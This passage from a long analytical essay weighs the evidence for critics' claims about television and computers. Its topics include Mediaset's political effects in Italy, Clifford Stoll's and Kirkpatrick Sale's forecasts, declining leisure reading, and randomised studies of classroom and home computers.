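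The effect was much larger among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985. Children and retired people also watched the most television. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength.

| Age in 1985 | Voted for Forza Italia | Interested in politics | Belonged to an association | Watched Mediaset's news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
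| Under 10 | +7.8 | −14.7 | −10.5 | No clear change |
| 55 and over | +9.8 | No clear change | No clear change | +17.0 |

The older viewers grew attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news bulletins, which favoured Berlusconi. Slanted news may therefore have influenced their votes more than game shows did.

The younger group did not watch more of Mediaset's news. As adults, they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth lower in literacy, though the literacy result could be due to chance. Durante and colleagues argue that these viewers grew up less able and less interested in public affairs, and so preferred politicians who were easy to understand. They checked the second half of this argument against party manifestos and 55 hours of televised appearances, and found that Berlusconi and his party used simpler language than most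 of their rivals.

The evidence on mental ability is weaker than the evidence on voting. The numeracy and literacy tests come from a survey of 4,598 adults, only some of whom had been young children in 1985. Durante and colleagues also had army test scores for 1.36 million conscripts who were between 7 and 12 that year. Among these conscripts, a stronger television signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. A loss of a quarter of a standard deviation would be several times larger on any plausible spread of scores. The conscripts' scores suggest a slight average loss, with somewhat more men at the very bottom, and that alone seems unlikely to have changed the votes of nearly 8% of a generation.

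In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Angelucci and De Sio (2023) argue that entertainment promotes particular values, and that these later shaped people's politics. This alternative explanation does not require viewers to have become less able. In a 2006 survey, they found that early access to Mediaset had larger and more reliable effects on people's values than on the political attitudes that Durante and colleagues studied.

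Tesei gave this explanation some support when he told Good Authority that imported series such as *Dynasty* and *Dallas* had introduced Italians to an American way of life. The two explanations are compatible, since a child could learn less from *Dallas* than from a documentary and also come to admire the rich. But they imply different remedies. If the harm comes from lost learning, a child needs fewer hours of entertainment and more of something demanding. If it comes from the programmes' values, equally light programmes with a wider range of outlooks might be enough, and Angelucci and De Sio recommend that kind of variety.

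Neither team has shown that the change it favours caused the votes. To do that, researchers would need something that altered viewers' values but not their abilities, or the reverse.

Turnout in Italy did not fall where Mediaset arrived early, although it had fallen in America when television arrived. One reason may be that Italians already had television, so it had already affected newspapers. Tesei warned against applying the results directly to recent populism, because Italy in the 1980s had no financial crisis like that of 2008 and no social media.

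### Soap operas and women's lives

If entertainment can change people's values, it may change some for the better. In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in rural India for three years as cable television reached some of their villages. Women who gained access became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more freedom to make their own decisions and had fewer children.

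Some of these women may have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of. That objection applies less to births, and research in Brazil points to a similar effect. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the dates when the network Globo reached different parts of the country to estimate its effect on births. Families in Globo's soap operas were much smaller than real Brazilian families, and women had fewer children once they could receive the channel. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Whether this was a benefit depends on whether the women wanted smaller families, but the soap operas at least showed them another way to live that they could consider.

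In India and Brazil, the television junk that Postman had expected to be harmless seems to have changed marriages and families. Mander's view that television serves only its owners also looks too simple. Globo's owners wanted an audience, but Brazilian women may also have benefited, in ways unrelated to the products advertised.

In *The American Mirage* (2025), the political scientist Eunji Kim argues that American reality television contests in which ordinary people become rich through talent and effort sustain the belief that anyone in America can get rich that way. In her experiments, watching such programmes strengthened that belief. Kim and Shawn Patterson also found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 Republican primaries in places where more people had watched him on *The Apprentice*. This resembles Berlusconi's success, but Trump appeared in his programme himself, so viewers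 may have been voting for a character they already knew.

### Form or content

The Italian results are better evidence for the effect of television's content than for the effect of the medium itself. Nearly every Italian could already watch RAI, so Durante and colleagues were comparing places that got commercial entertainment early with places that got it a few years later. But Mediaset broadcast for about 16 hours a day, compared with RAI's 11 in 1983, so some of the effect may come from longer viewing rather than from the programmes. The results from Brazil are clearer, because it is hard to explain why women would have smaller families without referring to the small families on screen.

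The fall in American turnout is the best evidence that television damaged politics as a medium, and not only through its programmes, although it doesn't support Postman's version of that claim. People can't read a newspaper while watching television closely, and a station reaches such a wide area that it has little reason to cover one district's election. Both are features of broadcast television, and better programmes could not remove the first. But the damage also depended on how little politics the early stations chose to show.

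Television's effect on turnout may depend more on the programmes than on the medium itself. Gentzkow cites a study that found some evidence that turnout rose when Fox News arrived on American cable systems. A channel full of politics may have brought out voters, whereas early television, with its fifteen minutes of news, had kept them at home.

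## What the computer critics claimed and forecast

The computer critics had few home computers to observe, so they had to guess more than the television critics did. Clifford Stoll and Kirkpatrick Sale made forecasts that events have since tested. Theodore Roszak and Neil Postman mainly criticised the promises that enthusiasts made for computers. Joseph Weizenbaum and Sven Birkerts mainly made value judgements. Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain decisions to a machine, and Birkerts wrote about what people lose when they stop reading books slowly.

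### Stoll's forecasts

Stoll's best-known forecasts come from "The Internet? Bah!", an early 1995 Newsweek article that The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints in full. Stoll was tired of hearing that networks would bring electronic town meetings, virtual communities and instant shopping, so he compared these promises with the network he used. When he searched the Web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he spent 15 minutes on files that included an eighth-grader's biography, a computer game that didn't work and a picture of a London monument. A candidate for county executive in Westchester, New York, had put every press release and position paper online, but fewer than 30 voters had logged in. Stoll also wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the Internet did in a month.

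This was reasonable evidence about the Internet of 1995, but it didn't show how fast the network was improving. Stoll also complained that nobody could take a laptop to the beach, an objection that depended on laptops staying the same size. WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published that spring, said little about the Web, which became popular the same year.

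Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* collects other forecasts he made in 1995, and the university also preserves one about office computers from the magazine Computerworld. The table gives scores for twelve forecasts from these sources and the Newsweek article.

| Stoll's forecast | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People will not soon buy books and newspapers over the Internet | False | Amazon began selling books online in July 1995 |
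| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | False | Most readers moved online and many papers closed |
| The telephone will not merge with the computer | False | Smartphones combined them |
| Phone books and corner video stores will not disappear | False | Both have nearly gone |
| Managers will not put everyone's desktop computer on the Internet | False | Most offices did so |
| Obscurity and the high cost of searching will protect privacy | False | Searching for a person became cheap |
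| Ethernet and coaxial cable will be obsolete within a decade | False | Both were still in wide use in 2005, in faster versions |
| Somebody will work out how to charge for online information within ten years | True | Newspapers and music shops were doing so by 2005 |
| People working from home will not replace offices | True | Most workers still go to a workplace |
| Publishers and libraries will never digitise all books | True so far | They have digitised tens of millions, but not all |
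| No computer network will change the way government works | Too vague | He didn't say what would count as a change |
| In 20 years computer-literate people will have lost touch with "what's important in society" | Too vague | The answer depends on what is important |

The forecast about offices was only partly right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) shows that on the days they worked in 2025, 70% of employed Americans did at least some of their work at their workplace, but 35% did at least some at home. Stoll had thought working from home might suit only jobs such as data entry and telephone sales, which cannot account for a third of the workforce.

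Stoll never forecast that the Internet would fail, although people often mock him for supposedly doing so. The Hustle's introduction says he predicted that the Internet would die after 1996, and includes a quotation that does not appear in the article below it. In May 1995 he told the Canadian magazine Maclean's that going online was worthwhile as long as people asked what they were getting out of it (Chidley, 1995, *Reality Check*).

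The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010) argued that someone with Stoll's technical background should have known better, but conceded that the Internet was a mess at the time. According to Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure*, Stoll joined a comment thread devoted to mocking him and wrote, "Wrong? Yep." He explained that he had been trying to counter the many claims that the Internet would solve everyone's problems.

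### Wrong about adoption, right about a cost

The claim that a technology will not work needs different evidence from the claim that it will do harm. The first is a forecast of what engineers can build and what people will buy, so prices, sales and working examples can settle it. Testing the second requires comparing the technology's users with similar people who go without it. Sales cannot settle whether a technology is harmful, as the history of cigarettes shows, and a harmful technology that sells well can do more damage because more people use it.

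Stoll often made both criticisms at once. He told Computerworld that managers would not connect every office computer to the Internet because clerks would waste time on the Web and outsiders could get at the company's information. Managers connected them anyway, but he was right about the security risk, and hackers have since broken into many companies.

He was also right about one harm of letting everybody publish. In Newsweek he described a network where messages went out unedited and the result was "harassment, and anonymous threats". He offered this as a reason to think the Internet was overrated, but it became popular and people were still harassed on it.

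Quartz gives Clifford Stoll too much credit for foreseeing information overload, which it blames for making people more anxious, angry and divided. Search engines soon solved his problem of finding the date of the Battle of Trafalgar online, and Quartz would need to compare people with more and less exposure to show that too much information causes anxiety or division. His narrower complaint, that readers don't know what to ignore, has held up better. A reader with no prior knowledge may still struggle to tell a sound medical page from a fraudulent one.

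### Sale's bet on the collapse of civilisation

Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) was a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early 1800s. He ended it by warning that neither societies nor ecosystems could withstand the computer age for more than a few decades. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, interviewed him that year and pressed him to say when the collapse would come. Sale had never thought about a date, and he recalls in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) that he finally "blurted out '2020'", which reminded him of eyesight and seemed far away.

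He was more precise about what the collapse would look like. Elon University preserves the three measures he gave Kelly:

- an economic collapse that would make the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless
- rebellions by the poor within rich countries, and by poor countries against rich ones
- environmental damage that would make places such as Australia and much of Africa unlivable

Kelly then bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", as Elon University records the wording. William Patrick, who edited both men's books, held the cheques.

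Patrick announced his decision on 31 December 2020, and Kelly (2021) published it in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. He awarded the economy to Kelly because the main currencies were sound and the Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000. He awarded the environment to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and record heat. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up, with a slight edge to Sale. Patrick called the overall result "a squeaker", but Kelly won because Sale needed all three disasters to happen together.

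Sale's forecast was false by every one of his own measures. The dollar still bought things, people still lived in Australia, and poor countries had not risen against rich ones. The decision looked close only because Kelly had bet that the world would not be "even close" to disaster. He later called "close" a poor choice of word for a bet.

Sale had admitted in 2019 that the collapse had not come, but he still thought it possible and counted 65 countries at war and 76 in some stage of collapse. The essay *Not the Monthly Post* defends the idea behind his forecast, that industrial societies cannot expand forever, and says his mistake was to expect a crash soon. That may be so, but if Sale had given no date, nobody could have shown that he was wrong. Kelly offered him a new bet of $2,000 on the next 25 years, and Sale declined.

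The outcome of the bet is also very weak evidence about the effects of computers, since civilisation could have collapsed in 2020 for other reasons or survived despite any harm they did. Patrick remarked that environmental problems have far more to do with older industry than with information technology.

### What more information can do

In *The Cult of Information* (1986), Roszak accepted that computers stored and sorted data very well, but objected to the promise that people with more data would think better. "The mind thinks with ideas, not with information," he wrote. One of his examples was the idea that all men are created equal, which nobody discovered by collecting facts about men. He also complained that enthusiasts had borrowed the prestige of "information" as a technical term. Engineers measure information by how much signal a message needs, whatever the message means, so a page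 of nonsense can contain as much of it as a page of philosophy.

Roszak was right to distinguish data from ideas, but he separated them too widely. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses by struggling with Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars, which did not fit the circles he had expected. A defender of Roszak could point out that Brahe had the same measurements and never saw an ellipse in them. Together, these points suggest that data can force people to give up a bad idea but seldom supply a better one. In 1986, this was a fair criticism of anyone selling computers as a way to make people wise.

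Roszak also warned that governments and companies could use computers to combine scattered records about a person and use them in ways the person had never agreed to. Stoll disagreed nine years later. He thought that many important computers would never join the network, and that most kept their records in such odd formats that matching them would not be worth the effort. Roszak was right, and companies now trade detailed profiles of people who have never heard of those companies. Stoll missed the danger because he had a low opinion of the technology and did not expect this use of it to work.

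In *Technopoly* (1992), Postman broadened Roszak's complaint. He defined a technopoly as a culture in which every part of life submits to technique and technology, and argued that people in such a culture gather information without asking what it is for. He wrote that very few political or personal problems arise from a lack of information. One of his examples was famine, which is not caused by a lack of data about food.

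To support his claim that very few problems arise from a lack of information, Postman chose problems for which the facts were already plentiful. But people on a coast need to know that a hurricane is coming, and a patient with an unexplained fever needs a diagnosis. "Very few" is too vague to score as true or false, though his advice to ask what problem a new machine solves is useful whether or not the claim is true.

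A deeper weakness of *Technopoly* is that Postman counted almost any procedure as a technology. He included opinion polls, intelligence tests and even marks for schoolwork, which he traced to the Cambridge tutor William Farish in 1792. He had good reason to worry about people who treat a number as the whole truth about a person. But if giving a student a mark is a step towards technopoly, the computer did not start the process, and it is hard to say what evidence would show that a country had escaped technopoly.

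### Weizenbaum on decisions for people

Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Users confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with such programs. This alarmed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

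He allowed that a computer might make psychiatric judgements or decide court cases, sometimes correctly. But he objected that it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, because it had never had a body, a childhood or a family and so could not know what its decisions meant to the people they affected.

A program with an excellent record therefore wouldn't refute Weizenbaum, though following his principle would then do more harm. Suppose a program predicts better than judges do which defendants will return for trial. A court that refuses to use it will jail some people who would have come back and release others who won't. Someone who agrees with Weizenbaum can accept these mistakes in order to have a judge who understands what jail is and can answer for the decision. Someone else may think that having such a judge doesn't justify jailing people who would have returned. Evidence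 can show how many people are in jail because the court refused to use the program, but it can't settle which view is right.

Weizenbaum made one forecast that can now be checked. He thought speech-recognition machines would be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford them, and that their main effect would be to make it easier to listen in on telephone calls. He was wrong about the price, since even cheap phones can now transcribe speech. His reasoning about eavesdropping still holds, because software can search far more calls than people can listen to. Like Stoll on office computers, he misjudged who would use a technology but correctly identified one of its dangers.

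### Birkerts and deep reading

In *The Gutenberg Elegies* (1994), Birkerts defended what he called deep reading, "the slow and meditative possession of a book". He became worried while teaching a college course on the American short story, when his students could not follow Henry James's "Brooksmith". They understood most of the words but not the style or the manner of thought. Birkerts concluded that people raised on electronic media were losing the patience such writing needs. He feared they would also lose some of the richness of their language, their sense of the past and their private inner life. The book ends with the advice to "refuse it", meaning the new electronic technology.

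Birkerts's central claim is a value judgement, that a life with slow reading is better than one without it. But he also believed that fewer people would read this way and that electronic media were the cause, which are factual claims. One class puzzled by Henry James is weak evidence for either, especially as Birkerts had no class from 1950 to compare it with and readers already found James difficult in his lifetime.

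### Leisure reading since 1994

Americans do read less for pleasure than they did. Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, used diaries in which 236,270 people aged 15 and over each accounted for one day between 2003 and 2023. The share who read for pleasure on that day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Those who still read spent longer on it, which partly made up for the loss:

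average reading time = share who read × time per reader

2004: 28% × about 82 minutes = 23 minutes

2023: 16% × 97 minutes = 16 minutes

A minority still reads for long enough to do the deep reading Birkerts admired, but it is shrinking and increasingly well educated. By 2023, people with postgraduate degrees were 2.8 times as likely to read on a given day as people with no more than a high school education.

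The diaries are better evidence than surveys that ask people how much they read in a year, because many people feel they ought to read and may exaggerate. But the diaries do not distinguish a novel from a magazine or an audiobook, and they probably leave out blogs and news on a phone, so someone who switched from a printed newspaper to the same stories on a screen may appear to have stopped reading. For books alone, Bone and colleagues cite a federal survey in which the share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022.

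Bone and colleagues did not test why reading declined, but they point to earlier evidence that it had been falling since the 1940s, long before home computers. Television still takes up much more of people's time than computers do. In 2025 Americans averaged 2.6 hours a day of television, 16 minutes of reading and about 13 minutes of leisure on a computer apart from games, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). These figures could understate the effect of phones, because the survey records only people's main activity and would miss a reader who checks messages every few pages.

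Surveys of children show the timing more clearly. The table shows the share who said they read for fun almost every day. The figures come from Infoplease's *Percentage Who Read Almost Every Day for Fun*, Pew Research Center's *Among many U.S. children, reading for fun has become less common* (2021) and the National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026).

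| Age | 1984 | 1999 | 2004 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 54% | 54% | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| 13 | 35% | 28% | 30% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| 17 | 31% | 25% | 22% | 19% | No data | No data |

By 2000 half of American homes had a computer, yet nine-year-olds read for fun about as often as they had in 1984. Teenagers read somewhat less. Reading for fun among younger children fell steeply only after 2012, when smartphones and tablets were spreading. The home computers of Birkerts's time are therefore an unlikely cause of that fall. Phones and tablets are a more plausible cause, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that they caused it, since schools and family life were changing in the same years.

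Children's reading skills have held up better than their enthusiasm for reading. The National Center for Education Statistics reports that nine-year-olds scored higher in reading in 2025 than in 1971, and that thirteen-year-olds scored about the same as in 1971, though lower than in 2020. The comparison with 1971 is evidence against any claim that electronic media have made children unable to read. It barely bears on Birkerts's argument, because the test uses short passages and mostly multiple-choice questions, and his students could have passed it. Nine-year-olds who read for fun almost daily score higher than those who seldom do, but NAEP's *Student Experiences*, a page from the same national assessment, warns that this link is not causal. Good readers may enjoy reading more.

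### Screens and paper

If the harm came from the screen itself, people should understand a text less well on a screen than on paper. Experiments can test this by giving people comparable texts in both forms. Salmerón and other researchers combined studies from 2000 to 2017 with 171,055 participants and found that people who read on screens scored 0.21 standard deviations lower, enough to move a reader from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. On tablets and e-readers, which are more like books, the difference is about half as large.

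This supports a claim about the medium, because the words were much the same on paper and on screen. But it doesn't support Birkerts's version very well, because he was thinking of people reading novels at their leisure. *Paper vs. screen* notes that paper's advantage in this research appeared with informative texts and not with stories, and was larger when readers had a time limit. Individual studies also disagree. *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* reports no difference between print and screen among children aged 11 and 12.

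Other research looks at people's usual reading habits. Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Leisure Digital Reading Habits and Text Comprehension*, combined results from 469,564 people and found only a small link between reading on screens for pleasure and text comprehension. The Star's *When it comes to boosting reading comprehension, print rules over screens* (2023) gives the correlation as 0.05, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for reading in print.

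The Star also quotes two of the researchers as saying that ten hours with printed books would probably improve a student's comprehension six to eight times as much as ten hours on digital devices. They seem to have got this figure by dividing correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 by 0.05, but a correlation measures how closely two things go together, not how much an hour of one adds to the other. Children who understand books easily are also more likely to choose them. Much of what people read on screens for pleasure is messages and short posts, so the comparison mixes the effect of the screen with the effect of what is on it.

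None of these studies tested deep reading as Birkerts described it. Researchers could test it by having people read the same long novel over several weeks, some on paper and some on a phone that also receives messages, and then checking who finished it and what they remembered a year later. A third group using an e-reader that does nothing else would help show whether any loss came from the screen or from the interruptions.

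## Computers in classrooms and loneliness online: what the studies found

Critics complained that computers in schools did little for learning and that going online made people lonelier. Both complaints were specific enough for researchers to test soon afterward, and the one about schools has held up much better.

### Promises and objections

In his 1996 campaign, President Clinton promised a future in which computers would be "as much a part of the classroom as blackboards", at an estimated cost of $40 billion to $100 billion over five years. A California task force asked the state for $11 billion and ranked computers above smaller classes and better pay for teachers. In "The Computer Delusion", Oppenheimer set out to answer five arguments behind such plans:

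- Computers improve teaching and raise achievement.
- Children who start late will be left behind.
- Future jobs will demand computer skills.
- Technology programmes will attract support from business.
- The Internet will connect pupils with teachers and experts elsewhere.

His strongest argument was about achievement. Schools that buy computers often change how they teach at the same time, and he objected that many favourable studies did not separate the effects of the computers from those of the teaching. Apple had given thirteen schools equipment worth more than $25 million over a decade, but there was little evidence that achievement had risen. Jane David, a consultant whom Apple hired to study the project, credited the teaching for most of what pupils learned. "If you took the computers out, there would still be good teaching there," she said. At a New Jersey middle school that the Clinton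 administration had celebrated, test scores rose after the school introduced longer classes and new books but before the computers arrived.

Oppenheimer also described what schools gave up for computers. One Los Angeles elementary school ended its music programme to hire a technology coordinator. Mansfield, Massachusetts, dropped proposed teaching posts in art, music and physical education, then spent $333,000 on computers. Oppenheimer doubted that early computer training justified these choices, and quoted Weizenbaum's remark that new students at MIT could learn all the computer skills they needed "in a summer". He suggested ending federal spending on classroom computers, but did not want to ban them.

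Jane Healy was more worried about children's development. Oppenheimer quotes her book *Endangered Minds* (1990), in which she argued that young children learn to reason by moving, touching and building things. In *Failure to Connect* (1998) she advised parents to keep most children away from computers until they were about seven.

Larry Cuban, a Stanford education professor and former school superintendent, thought computers would make little difference because teachers would hardly use them. He had found the same pattern with film, radio and television: promoters made large promises, teachers never really adopted the equipment, and schools eventually blamed the machine and bought the next one. For *Oversold and Underused* (2001), he visited schools in Silicon Valley, where computers were plentiful, and found that most teachers used them seldom or only to support their usual lessons. In *The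 Laptop Revolution Has No Clothes* (2006), he recalled that promoters had called him a Luddite for pointing out that no evidence justified the expense.

Supporters replied that the critics did not know the research. A contributor to THE Journal's *Answering The Atlantic Monthly* (1997) called Oppenheimer's article misleading and wrote that "proper use of technology" improves education, which is compatible with Oppenheimer's claim that *most* uses did not. Bracey (1998), who sat on Clinton's advisory council, objected in *Teachers and Technology* that Oppenheimer had wrongly described its members as uniformly in favour of technology. A writer in The American Prospect (2001) conceded that earlier classroom technology had generally disappointed, but expected networked computers to do better because people could also use them to communicate.

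### Computers in Israeli schools

In 1994 the Israeli State Lottery began to pay for school computers under a programme called Tomorrow-98. Over three years the programme supplied 35,000 machines to 905 schools, along with software and teacher training. *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning* (Angrist and Lavy, 2002) used the programme as a natural experiment. The paper compared June 1996 test scores in schools that had received the computers with scores in schools that had applied but not received them, adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and any computers the schools already owned.

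Fourth-grade mathematics teachers in the funded schools used computers much more than other teachers did. Their pupils scored 0.20 to 0.24 standard deviations lower in mathematics, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. Differences in fourth-grade Hebrew, and in both subjects in eighth grade, were small enough to be due to chance. The programme had hardly changed how eighth-grade teachers taught, so a large change in their pupils' scores would have been surprising.

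The mathematics comparison covered 3,271 pupils in 122 schools, but only about one pupil in six attended a school with the new computers, so the estimated loss depends on perhaps twenty schools. Angrist and Lavy checked whether those schools were unusual by comparing them only with schools that received their computers after the test, and the result barely changed. When they used the towns' own rankings of applicants to predict which schools would get computers, the estimated loss shrank and was mostly indistinguishable from zero. The study is good evidence that the computers did not help with mathematics in the short run, but weaker evidence that they did harm. The schools had owned the computers for about a year on average, so some of the loss may have come from the disruption of changing teaching methods.

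In a simpler comparison, fourth-graders whose teachers used computers more did slightly better in mathematics, though the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage disappeared when the economists compared schools within the same town. They suspected that schools in prosperous neighbourhoods could raise more money from parents for equipment. Oppenheimer had complained about research with this kind of flaw.

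At $3,000 a machine, an average funded school received $120,000 worth of computers. Angrist and Lavy calculated that, since the machines would wear out or become obsolete, each school was giving up about one teacher a year to have them. Their earlier research in Israel had found that smaller classes and better-trained teachers raised achievement, so they concluded that the money would have been better spent elsewhere.

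### Free computers at home

A home computer does not replace a teacher's lessons, so it might help where a school computer does not. Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, tested this with 1,123 pupils without a home computer, in grades 6 to 10 at 15 California schools. They gave computers to 559 randomly chosen pupils during the autumn and to the rest at the end of the school year. They offered no training, because they wanted to measure the effect of the computer alone.

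Pupils who got a computer early spent about two and a half more hours a week on computers than the others. They reported an extra 0.8 hours each of schoolwork and games on the computer, and 0.6 hours of social networking. They did the same amount of homework overall, and their grades did not change. Test scores were 0.05 SD lower in English and 0.06 SD lower in mathematics, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

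Fairlie and Robinson concluded that they could rule out even modest effects in either direction. That is a little too confident. Their range for English ran from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.05, but it describes the effect of being offered a computer early. By the end of the year 26% of the comparison group had a computer, and only 81% of the others said they did. A rough correction for that overlap gives:

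effect of having a computer = effect of the offer ÷ difference in ownership

largest loss not ruled out: −0.15 SD ÷ 0.55 = −0.27 SD

largest gain not ruled out: +0.05 SD ÷ 0.55 = +0.09 SD

The correction probably goes too far, because some pupils who reported having no computer did have one. Even so, the trial's results are consistent with a moderate loss but not with the large gain that enthusiasts had promised. In an earlier study of poor families in Romania, vouchers for home computers lowered children's grades but improved their computer skills and cognitive test scores. J-PAL's *Impact of Home Computers on the Academic Achievement of Low-Income Children* suggests that the computers were more of a novelty in Romania, where children mostly used them for games.

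### One laptop for every child in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project from the MIT Media Lab, went much further than Clinton had. Its founders announced a "$100 laptop" in 2005, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought some 900,000, more than any other country. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 rural primary schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had not improved scores in mathematics or language.

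Defenders could reasonably answer that 15 months was too short for teachers to learn new methods. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (*Laptops in the Long Run*, 2025) followed a different group of 531 schools for ten years. The government had chosen 296 of them at random to receive laptops in 2009. Second-graders in those schools did no better in national tests than those in the other schools in any period up to 2016. Cueto and colleagues' 2024 working paper found that average gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading were very unlikely. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point.

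Cueto and colleagues also tracked individual pupils as they grew up. Those from laptop schools were as likely as others to finish primary and secondary school and to enrol at university. They may have been slightly less likely to finish primary school on time, but that result is uncertain. The comparison schools gradually acquired laptops too, reaching 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would make any effect look smaller. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a later summary by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), reports that the results were the same for the early years, when the gap in laptops between the schools was wider.

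The laptops did improve pupils' skill in using them, by 0.40 SD, but pupils became little better with ordinary desktop computers and no better at using the Internet. This supports an engineer Oppenheimer quoted, who warned that teaching children particular tools limits their knowledge to those tools. Pupils' scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary did not change.

Lessons also changed little. The programme was supposed to give teachers 40 hours of training, but many never received it, and on average teachers' digital skills did not improve. The laptops had no Internet connection. A separate study that Cueto and colleagues cite found that connecting Peruvian schools to the Internet raised scores by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. That study did not assign connections at random, but it is a reason to think that some uses of computers take years to show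 their full benefit.

### Software that adapts to each pupil

The most favourable result comes from an after-school programme in Delhi, where pupils in the same grade differed enormously in what they knew, and textbook lessons were far too hard for many of them. The programme's software tested each pupil and set work at the right level, so an eighth grader could practise arithmetic from several grades earlier.

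For *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian awarded vouchers for the programme by lottery. The trial had 619 pupils (J-PAL, *Disrupting Education?*). After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the losers in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Weaker and stronger pupils gained similar amounts, but the gain mattered more to the weaker ones, who were learning almost nothing from school alone.

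| | What pupils received | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, fourth grade | School computers, software and some teacher training | −0.20 to −0.24 SD | No clear effect |
| California | A home computer | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Peru | A laptop each and some teacher training | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| India | Adaptive software and tutoring after school | +0.37 SD | +0.23 SD |

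One explanation for these results is that a computer helps when it gives pupils instruction they can follow and would not otherwise get. This explains the results better than whether schools merely handed out computers or had someone teach with them. That distinction fits the Californian and Peruvian results, but it fits Israel's less well, because the Israeli programme included software and training, and the fourth-grade teachers did use the computers.

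The Delhi trial also gave pupils more teaching. Winners attended sessions outside school hours, and half of each session was small-group tutoring with an assistant. To raise scores, the programme only had to be better than whatever pupils otherwise did after school, while the Israeli computer lessons had to be better than the ordinary mathematics lessons they replaced. To measure the effect of the software alone, researchers would need another group that spent the same hours with a tutor and a workbook.

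Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, conclude that schools could run adaptive software in a shared computer room without buying every child a machine. In VoxDev's *How technology can drive student performance*, Muralidharan says it is a mistake to generalise about educational technology as a whole, because the results depend on what the technology does. His point counts against claims about the medium itself, whether they come from Clinton or from a critic who says that no learning happens on a screen.

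### How fair the school critics were

Oppenheimer's claim about the evidence in 1997 was largely true. Five years later, Angrist and Lavy still described the research as limited and mixed, with few rigorous studies. Oppenheimer was also right to limit his claim to "most uses", and he noted that children with disabilities benefited consistently. He treated the other benefits fairly too, admiring a San Francisco class that built a tiny electric car with old computers and Lego, and accepting that word processors encouraged children to write.

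He applied looser standards to evidence that supported his view. He dismissed a review of 254 studies for its lack of scientific controls, then reported that a reading program had cut children's creativity by half, based on one study of 49 pupils. His later conclusion that classroom computers had been almost entirely wasteful is harder to defend. The results from Israel and Peru support it as a description of two large programmes, but the Delhi trial shows that the waste was avoidable.

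Cuban was right that many teachers would not change their methods, as studies in Peru and in Israeli middle schools later confirmed. But his word "underused" suggests that more use would have helped, and in Israel's fourth-grade mathematics classes, teachers used the computers more and scores did not rise. His complaint that schools had spent the money before anyone had shown a benefit was better supported.

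Healy's claim remains mostly untested, because the youngest children in these studies were in second grade, about the age at which she thought computers became acceptable. She justified her warning partly with the idea that screens exercise mainly the left half of the brain, which greatly oversimplifies how brains work. When Oppenheimer asked the neurobiologist Harry Chugani about computers' effect on the brain, he answered, "I don't think we know anything about it." Her advice to wait was a defensible precaution, since a five-year-old loses little by starting later, but she had no good evidence that early use damaged reasoning. The unchanged reasoning scores in Peru are mildly reassuring about older children.

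### The Internet Paradox

Oppenheimer also reported a fear among child-development specialists that computers encourage social isolation. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut and colleagues, 1998), a Carnegie Mellon University study, seemed to find such isolation in adults and teenagers. It followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one or two years online. The researchers supplied each family with a computer, an Internet connection and email accounts, and recorded how much each person used them.

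Kraut and colleagues found that people who used the Internet more came to talk less with their families, have fewer social contacts, and feel lonelier and more depressed. They called this a paradox because people mainly used the Internet to communicate, and communicating usually does people good. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) described the effects as "small but reliable" in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. The New York Times put the story on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". A Belfer Center commentary presented a hypothetical in which worried parents decide to get rid of the family's Internet connection.

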